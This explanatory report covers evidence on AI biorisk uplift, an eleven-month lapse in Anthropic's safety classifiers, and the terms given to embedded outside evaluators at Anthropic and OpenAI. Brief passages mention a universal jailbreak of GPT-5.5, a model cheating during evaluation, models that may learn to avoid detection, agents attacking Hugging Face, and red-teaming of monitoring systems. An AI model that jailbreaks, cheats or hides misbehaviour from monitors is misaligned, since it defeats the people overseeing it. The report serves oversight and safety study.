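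That reason doesn't apply to everything Anthropic leaves out. The company could publish each participant's total score, when it set its thresholds, and how often two graders agreed, without helping anyone make a weapon. A vetted outsider could also inspect the secret material and publish only a judgement of it.

The company chooses and pays most of the people who produce the evidence. The consulting firm Deloitte designed the Opus 4.5 trial and its marking scheme. According to the Future of Life Institute, Deloitte also marked an earlier trial, in which groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to plan how to acquire a weapon. There is no sign that Deloitte marked generously, but outsiders have no other marks to compare with its own. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested Opus 4.5 over one week, but Anthropic's card describes only what the centre looked for, not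 what it found.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of a later model's card, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably doesn't reach CB-2. But it objects that the verdict may depend on fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons. It also notes that Anthropic let outsiders examine the model for other risks, such as autonomy, but disclosed no outside examination for biology. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has reviewed the private evidence behind a recent risk report, which shows that such an examination is possible.

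The critique also suggests that one automated test underestimates the model. The task is to produce RNA sequences that perform a function well, and Mythos Preview's average score was higher than those of at least three-quarters of 57 human specialists. The specialists had two to three hours, worth $150 to $250 an hour, while the model had a million tokens, worth about $50 at the price of Fable 5.1. The critique estimates that the specialists had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, although its own prices imply 6 to 15 times. A larger budget might well have raised the model's score.

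Written plans are also a poor substitute for laboratory work, so the trials may overstate or understate the danger. Anthropic stresses that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out. But real attackers would have months instead of 16 hours, and could find and fix mistakes that a grader counts as fatal. Active Site and others have run trials in real laboratories, but with novices rather than the experts whom CB-2 concerns. Most tests also cover only the design and production of a pathogen. Jasper Götting of SecureBio says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that researchers understand the operational side of an attack less well.

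One of the better features of Anthropic's method is that it measures uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023, when AI was much weaker. If it compared each model only with the previous one, small gains could add up to a large one without any single test showing a worrying increase.

### Eleven months without the filters

A company's public statements about risk depend on its safeguards as well as its tests, and Anthropic has had to correct itself on the safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists switching on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 among the company's successes. Those safeguards include classifiers, programs that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed that from May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers had not covered the platforms on which contractors rate and test its models.

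The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record-keeping that would have revealed the problem. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, in many cases without checks that could have stopped even a CB-1 attacker.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and 757 of these came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from official red-teaming exercises. Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

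This is decent evidence that nothing terrible happened, but it is weakest for red-teamers, the group most likely to include an attacker. Anthropic admits that a vendor could probably have hired a malicious person as a red-teamer, and that person's requests would have looked like part of the job. Staff read only 30 of those 378 transcripts. If one in 20 had been real misuse, a sample of 30 would have had about a one-in-five chance of missing all of it.

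The discovery led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". Anthropic later said that its February report had not considered these platforms. No outsider could have made this correction, because only Anthropic held the transcripts containing the evidence, and METR's review of the report dealt with a different section.

Anthropic had little to gain from publishing the failure, which makes its account of the basic facts believable. Its conclusion that the gap very probably did no harm deserves more caution, since the company and its own model did the checking. Anthropic thinks the discovery makes it more likely that similar gaps exist. The Next Web knows of no rival that has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, which could mean that rivals' filters never failed or that nobody has looked for failures.

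## Independent trials of whether AI helps novices in biology

The companies' own trials mostly test whether AI helps people write plans. Testing whether it helps them do laboratory work requires a wet-lab trial, in which participants carry out physical experiments. Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest so far. From June to August 2025, it gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks, and about half of the participants could use AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant difference between the two groups in how many people completed the main tasks.

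Earlier studies were smaller or involved no laboratory work. In 2024 the research organisation RAND reported an exercise in which people planned biological attacks with or without a language model. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that the exercise found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. A later pilot put ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with wet-lab experience, through a three-day laboratory procedure. Some had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the others had only the internet. If there were five people in each group, even a difference of four successes in one group and one in the other would not have been statistically significant.

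### The Active Site trial

Most participants (81%) were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The internet group could use search engines, YouTube, textbooks and scientific papers. The AI group had all of that plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers.

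Participants worked alone in up to 39 sessions of four hours each. The laboratory had all the equipment they needed, but staff gave them only a goal for each task. They had to find a method themselves and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The five tasks model steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody built anything dangerous. The main measure, which the team registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks.

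| Task | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
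| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The best evidence that AI helped comes from the cell-growing task. If AI made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would occur by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded, against 63% of those without, a gap that would occur by chance 2.5% of the time. But the team tested several tasks in two sets of participants without adjusting for the number of tests, so one result below 5% isn't very surprising. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average.

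The AI group also made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps aren't independent, so this is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so a few extra people in the AI group starting a task can put that group ahead at every later step.

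Active Site is independent of the AI companies but has links to them. One of its funders is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, which had a representative on the board that advised on the study and authorised its publication. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped with design and operations. A finding of no significant uplift is convenient for those companies. However, the team registered its main measure before the trial and wrote its analysis code before it knew who was in which group, which left little room to bias the result. It lowered the pass mark for producing the virus after the trial ended, but it still didn't know who was in which group.

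### What 153 people can show

The trial was large for its kind but too small to reliably detect a difference in such a rare outcome. Based on pilot work, the team assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. With those rates, 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted rates of 12% and 27%. The actual rates were far lower in both groups.

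Five people in the internet group succeeded, so at least 13 in the AI group would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant. That is 17% of the AI group, more than two and a half times the internet group's rate.

If the true completion rate with only the internet is 6.6%, doubling the odds of success with AI would raise it to about 12%, and tripling them would raise it to about 17%. Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting the smaller benefit and a 73% chance of detecting the larger one. A calculation using the exact test they applied to the results gives lower chances, reaching 80%, the conventional target, only if AI raised completion to about 22%, more than three times the rate without it.

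The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting completion by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6. The result therefore counts against a very large effect but can't exclude a moderate one. The trial found no significant uplift, but it didn't show that AI gives no uplift.

The team later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. It estimates that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. (The main result has the same upper limit by coincidence.) The model gives a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4, which is the same model's estimate for the three core tasks.

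The pooled estimate uses more information than the main result, because dozens of people succeeded at some of the tasks. But the team chose this method after seeing how few people had finished, and the estimate depends on the assumption that the effects on different tasks are related. It is a reasonable best guess that there is a modest benefit, but it is weaker evidence than a result of the same size on the main measure would have been.

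### A fourfold gain at the computer

Another study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a much bigger effect. In the study, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The data company Scale AI and SecureBio ran the study with academic colleagues. Participants did all the work on a computer.

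The study covered eight sets of tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did the six sets of written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, with science backgrounds and programming experience, did the two longer sets, each person working either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

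One of the eight sets was SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has influenced companies' decisions about safeguards. It has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. In the version Zhang and colleagues describe, each question lists 4 to 10 statements and the person must identify every true one, so guessing rarely works. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives the scores.

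| Who took the test | Average score |
|---|---|
| Expert virologists without AI | 22% |
| Novices with AI | 28% |
| The latest models alone | 55 to 61% |

The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't consult colleagues as they would at work, so the novices' score doesn't mean that novices could replace them. The models outscored the novices partly because the novices used mid-2025 models, while the scores in the last row are for later ones. But Zhang and colleagues found that even models available at the time often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices didn't use them as effectively as they could have.

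The fourfold gain started from a very low level. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%. Since 17 is only 3.4 times 5, the figure of 4.16 probably comes from a statistical model rather than from dividing one average by the other. Scale AI wrote in its summary that an AI model can, in some cases, approximate years of biology study in hours. That description is generous, because novices using AI still got about five in six answers wrong, although the experts also got most of the virology questions wrong.

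The study has other weaknesses. Ten people supplied the data for six of the eight sets, and a few participants found questions from two of those sets posted online. In one of the longer tasks, the researchers gave all participants the published paper the task was based on, which probably reduced the advantage of having AI. These problems could distort the ratio, but they are unlikely to account for a gain this large.

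### How both results can hold

The two studies used the same generation of models, so differences between models can't explain much of the gap. Zhang and colleagues tested knowledge while Active Site tested practical skill, which probably explains part of the gap but can't explain all of it.

Suppose a laboratory task requires a correct plan and the skill to carry it out. 10% of people find a correct plan without AI and 40% find one with it, and half of those with a correct plan have the skill to carry it out. Then 5% succeed without AI and 20% succeed with it, so a fourfold gain in planning produces a fourfold gain in results. If only a tenth had the skill, 1% would succeed without AI and 4% with it, which is still a fourfold gain.

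The gain from AI shrank in the laboratory, so AI must have improved people's plans there less than it improved their answers at a computer. One likely reason is that people in the laboratory got more feedback. Someone answering a test question usually gets one chance, but participants in Active Site's trial had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, and could have their DNA samples checked within a day. Participants with only the internet could therefore correct a bad plan.

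The other likely reason is that novices can be four times as accurate with AI and still get most answers wrong. A novice whose AI-assisted answers are right 17% of the time would get two independent answers right only about 3% of the time. A laboratory task may depend on several such answers, and one mistake can spoil the result. The models in the trial could therefore have been much better than a search engine for individual questions and still have led many people to the wrong materials.

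### What the transcripts show

SecureBio and RAND have since used the chat logs and laboratory notebooks of the trial's participants to find out where people went wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, published on 6 November 2026, examines the DNA task. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable way to join them, then join them in the laboratory. Choosing the pieces and the method needs no manual skill, so a good AI model should be able to help with it.

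Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials requested the correct ones. Only 12 of the 56 succeeded. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct, and their notebooks show that they often used the wrong ones, so difficulty with bench work may not explain all the failures.

| Stage in the DNA task | People in the AI group |
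|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right DNA in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked and 17 had a workable one. Among all those with a workable plan, 12 of 29 (41%) succeeded, about twice the 21% rate based on the original count.

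This considerably weakens the explanation that novices failed mainly because they lacked hands-on skill, but doesn't rule it out, because more than half of those with a workable plan still failed. The 41% may also be too high for novices in general, since people who worked out a correct plan were probably more careful or more capable than the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those with wrong plans might have failed at the bench even with correct ones.

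Bad advice could have hidden a real benefit from AI. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, the AI group would have had about 25 successes instead of 12. The difference from the internet group, which had 14, would then have been statistically significant on the trial's own test. This is a rough, optimistic estimate.

Hong and colleagues had already reported in the original paper that models frequently gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials for this task. Participants with AI submitted their first request sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to request the correct materials. Joe Torres, who led the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models often gave quick, plausible answers that were wrong.

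The DNA task was the only one of the five at which the AI group did worse, though the team had expected AI to help more with it than with either of the other core tasks. In planning the trial, the team assumed that 85.5% of people would succeed at it with AI and 58.5% without. Heavier use of AI didn't predict success at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. This may be because novices have little chance of noticing that a confident answer is wrong.

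### How hard it is to learn laboratory skills

People who doubt that AI makes biological weapons much easier to build often point to tacit knowledge, which is skill that is learned through practice and hard to write down. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues that instructions have been available for decades and that biologists learn to carry them out by working under someone experienced. She writes that even moving liquid with a pipette takes a feel for the material, and that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get it right.

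SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak disagree. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they separate routine laboratory skills from expert judgement. They think a person can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and a whole procedure in weeks to months. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only these routine skills, so inexperience offers less protection than many people assume.

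The trial gives each side some support. Without a teacher or AI, about 78% of the internet group learned to measure small volumes accurately, and 55% grew cells. That fits Jia and colleagues' estimate for manual techniques and is hard to reconcile with the claim that beginners need an apprenticeship for basic work. But only about 6% of all participants completed the three core tasks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and 156 hours to use it. Jia and colleagues also cite the thousands of school and university students who enter a biology competition each year, but many of them have teachers, and the trial's participants had nobody to ask.

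Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. This supports Olvera's view that text is a poor way to teach some skills. But if people can learn much of what they need from videos, without an apprenticeship, tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than her argument suggests. The models could also have helped with visual problems, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

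### Novices or trained people

The trial measured how much AI helped beginners, but it may help other people more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology could gain more because they can ask precise questions and spot bad answers. This is plausible because someone who could recognise an unsuitable piece of DNA would have avoided the most common mistake in the DNA task.

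A ratio can also mislead about which group matters more. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 novices and 100 trained people attempt a difficult project. AI raises the novices' success rate from 0.1% to 0.4% and the trained people's from 10% to 15%. The novices' rate quadruples while the trained people's rises by half, but AI adds three successful novices and five successful trained people. Judging the danger requires knowing how many people of each kind would try, which a laboratory trial can't measure.

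In Active Site's trial, prior experience made no clear difference to how much AI helped people grow cells, but nearly all the participants were beginners, so the trial would probably have missed even a substantial difference. General reasoning ability mattered more clearly, as people who scored one standard deviation higher on a reasoning test had about 1.9 times the odds of growing cells successfully. People with AI had about 1.8 times the odds of those without it, so a novice who scores one standard deviation above average may do as well without AI as an average novice does with it.

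Active Site wants to run similar trials with other groups, such as PhD students. The developers have tested biologists with PhDs, but on written plans rather than lab work. By late November 2026 nobody appeared to have published a randomised wet-lab trial of comparable size with experienced participants, although the threshold Anthropic still treats as uncrossed is about experts.

### One step or the whole chain

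A trial of separate tasks also leaves out much of what an attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues didn't test whether participants could obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, says that testing the risk from start to finish is really hard, so researchers rely on snapshots of particular stages.

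Combining snapshots is difficult because small gains can multiply. If AI made each of three independent steps 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole chain would be 2.9 times as likely to succeed. Active Site explains its low completion rate with the same kind of multiplication, but the steps in its trial weren't independent. If they had been, multiplying the internet group's success rates for the three core tasks shows that about one person would have been expected to finish all three. Five did. Some people were good at several tasks, and everyone had to grow cells successfully before attempting the virus.

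This overlap is a reason not to multiply the average gain three times. The team's model, which allows for differences in ability between people, estimates the gain across the core tasks at 1.32, well below 2.9. But if one step in a longer chain stops nearly everyone and AI solves that step, the effect on the whole chain could be much larger than the average effect on a task.

Participants in the trial had free access to a working laboratory, which made the tasks easier than they would be for someone starting with nothing. But they couldn't study at home, ask an expert or continue after eight weeks, as an attacker might. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

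### Newer models

The models in the trial were out of date by the time the results came out. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes the team found in the transcripts, and answer badly written questions much better. The second improvement could help novices a great deal, because they often don't know which details to include.

They conclude that a trial with newer models could find greater uplift. The prediction is reasonable, but it comes from analysing the models' advice, not from watching people use it. A correct plan would have given more participants a chance to succeed, but the 17 who failed with workable plans would still have needed better technique or better help in the lab. SecureBio also has a stake in the argument, since it exists to reduce biological risks.

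Models that give better advice on a known procedure don't necessarily have good scientific judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five 2026 models on 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. Each model was given the evidence available at the time and had to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The models usually interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

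However, one-sentence hints were enough to show that the models had the relevant knowledge. An experienced biologist might give such a hint without thinking about it, but a novice couldn't, which is another reason to test trained people. The benchmark comes from Gamow Labs, a company that is looking for partners to work on it, and each model attempted each task only once. The models also worked alone, so their scores don't measure how much a person would gain from using them.

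As of late November 2026, no wet-lab trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published. In a post on lessons from the Active Site trial, METR (2026) explains that skilled people, especially those who can run the operation, are scarcer than money. The trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Preparation should be quicker next time, but eight weeks in the laboratory is already long given how often new models are released.

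The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which has a mandate to make sure AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, could run further trials. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies could therefore supply two-thirds of the resources of a lab that may test their models. That needn't bias the results if the lab registers its methods in advance, as Active Site did, and can publish without the companies' approval.

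## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders who tested a frontier developer's unreleased models could usually publish only what the developer allowed. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that these teams would check only for confidential information, and it says their review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

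METR had better terms for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, and METR wrote each company a private report. According to METR's posts in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which non-public evidence went into the public version but had no editorial control. A company could therefore remove a fact but not rewrite METR's opinion of it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

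Government testers also faced limits. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 in April, the institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed this. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the fix worked.

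METR's post on Sol explains why even good access before a release is not enough. Sol's cheating was easy to see, and OpenAI had reported other misbehaviour to METR. This reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model shows less misbehaviour, it may be better behaved or may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that finding out which is true requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

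### The autumn agreements

In September Amodei promised to put outside evaluators inside Anthropic and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access".

Anthropic moved first. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. The team has six people, with company hardware and office space, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluator:

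- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public.
- Those in the third have similar publication rights and nearly the access of an employee. METR is the only one so far.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators. Apollo Research will examine whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will check the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

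Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the most detail about OpenAI's terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, gives some detail about Anthropic's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
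|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | No number announced, and OpenAI must approve each person |
| Duration | Under way since October | Four months | Six weeks from early December, with a longer follow-up planned |
| Material seen | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, versions saved during training, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
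| Choice of interviewees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves them in advance, and Apollo can ask for others | OpenAI approves them in advance |
| Who pays | METR takes no payment | Unclear | Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers computing |
| What the company may remove | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, plus all results on internal-only models |
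| May evaluators say so? | Yes, and they may dispute it publicly | Yes, and they may explain how it affects their conclusions | Yes, if it meaningfully affected their conclusions |

OpenAI has said less about its terms with the other two, METR and Goodfire. METR can set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and the access the two sides agree on. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish findings. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, and the work could make OpenAI's models safer without helping the public check any of the company's claims.

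The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in the table. An unreleased model ran most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If Transluce found a similar model deceiving its supervisors, it could not publish the result while the model stayed in-house. Transluce would have to report the result privately to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings. The committee is a real check on OpenAI's executives, but outsiders would have to trust it to act.

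### Trade secrets

The companies want secrecy mainly because an evaluator's report could help their competitors. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters in October that the companies also worry evaluators could take what they learn to a rival. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

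These fears have some basis. According to METR's *Updates*, METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But an organisation that holds secrets from several frontier developers is an attractive target, and becomes more attractive as its access grows.

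Evaluators accept that companies need to protect some information. METR called it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for intellectual property. But some facts are both commercially valuable and necessary for judging a risk. For example, a training method that makes research much faster is worth a lot to a rival and is also evidence of how soon AI could improve itself.

METR studied the pace of research at Anthropic. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in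 October 2026* (2026) includes a table showing which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who responded to the study, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", ETV Bharat reports. The argument is good because publishing the method could increase the danger METR was studying. It also suits Anthropic, because the redactions protect its lead.

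The redactions matter more because much of the hidden evidence, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. A second group could read the full report under the same confidentiality rules and publish only whether it agreed with METR, which would check METR's interpretation without making any secrets public.

Anthropic's October agreement should allow METR to publish more. The earlier terms restricted any non-public information, while the new ones restrict only narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. But Anthropic describes training methods and computing power as commercially sensitive, and if it can still redact those, the next study of its research could have gaps as large as the last one's.

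### Control over what evaluators publish

The companies' first offers were less generous than their public promises. On 5 October, both were still seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' sources. Three days later, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

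Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

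A trial period for new evaluators is reasonable in principle, because an inexperienced team could misread an internal record or publish something dangerous. But Reuters reports that SecureBio is in the first tier, even though it has already published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. SecureBio is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report, so Anthropic has a veto over an outside check of one of its most serious claims. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

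OpenAI has added an unusual rule that Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the system's records. If Apollo couldn't find the gap there and OpenAI refused to attest to it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to provide an attestation and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

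The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, which evaluators should also want to keep out of their reports. But OpenAI controls the attestation and much of the evidence that could replace it. Apollo's right to report a refusal is therefore valuable, because a report with many refusals would look bad for OpenAI.

Evaluators have set out their own terms. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, signed a public letter in September calling for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. In October METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's agreement with METR is fairly close to that proposal. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo lets the evaluators be open about redactions, but they need permission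 for many of their interviews.

### Choosing and paying the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own outside evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research had admitted to feeling this pressure when they wrote up the Hugging Face attack.

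METR's history with Anthropic is some evidence that a critical evaluator can be invited back. In May, METR criticised the staff survey behind one of Anthropic's main claims about automated research, and in August Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. This is only one case, though, and nobody outside the companies knows which evaluators they decided not to invite.

OpenAI can also reject individual members of Transluce's team. Transluce says the screening can cover security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI should check these things before letting outsiders see its models, but it could also use this power to keep out someone whose past work had embarrassed it. Such abuse would be easier to spot if OpenAI published the number of people it rejects and the general reason for each rejection.

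Commercial ties are a more obvious problem. In September Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI, but Accenture has that knowledge because it makes money helping businesses and governments deploy AI. A finding that frontier models are too dangerous to use would hurt that business.

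Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. If some of its $1 billion pays for Accenture's evaluations, Accenture may struggle to meet that standard. Marc Warner, who runs Faculty, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical because evaluators are useful only if people trust what they report. So far Anthropic has given its other partners less access and weaker publication rights than it has given METR, so readers of Faculty's reports may have few ways to judge its independence.

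Goodfire has a different kind of tie to OpenAI. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal suggests that Goodfire cares about its independence, but it would still be awkward for Goodfire to report impartially on a possible buyer.

METR avoids much of this by not accepting payment for its evaluations. METR's *Featured Research* discloses that companies have provided access and tokens, which are worth a lot to an organisation that uses AI to analyse millions of words. Donors pay for the rest, and METR announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. By comparison, Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest an average of at least $400 million a year. If most evaluators come to depend on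 industry money, non-profits such as METR may end up doing a small share of the work.

### Six people in a large company

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its arrangement with bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Krell pointed out that large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of experience. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents.

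Six people is still more than METR had before. Its 11-week study took about 27 person-weeks, and six people can do that much work in less than five weeks. Smaller teams have also found flaws. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, with a similar result.

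Finding a flaw is easier than showing that there are none. If 5% of a company's test runs contain a certain kind of misbehaviour, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one of 10,000 runs contains it, the chance falls to 0.6%. A small team that draws its own sample can therefore check common practices fairly well, but it will probably miss a rare disaster unless someone tells it where to look.

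Having AI do the reading helps only partly. After the Hugging Face investigation, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the AI agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

### Whether employees can speak freely

Employees can make up for a small team of evaluators because they know where the problems are. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in an NPR story that employees "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She thought only two of OpenAI's four evaluators would really be able to talk to employees.

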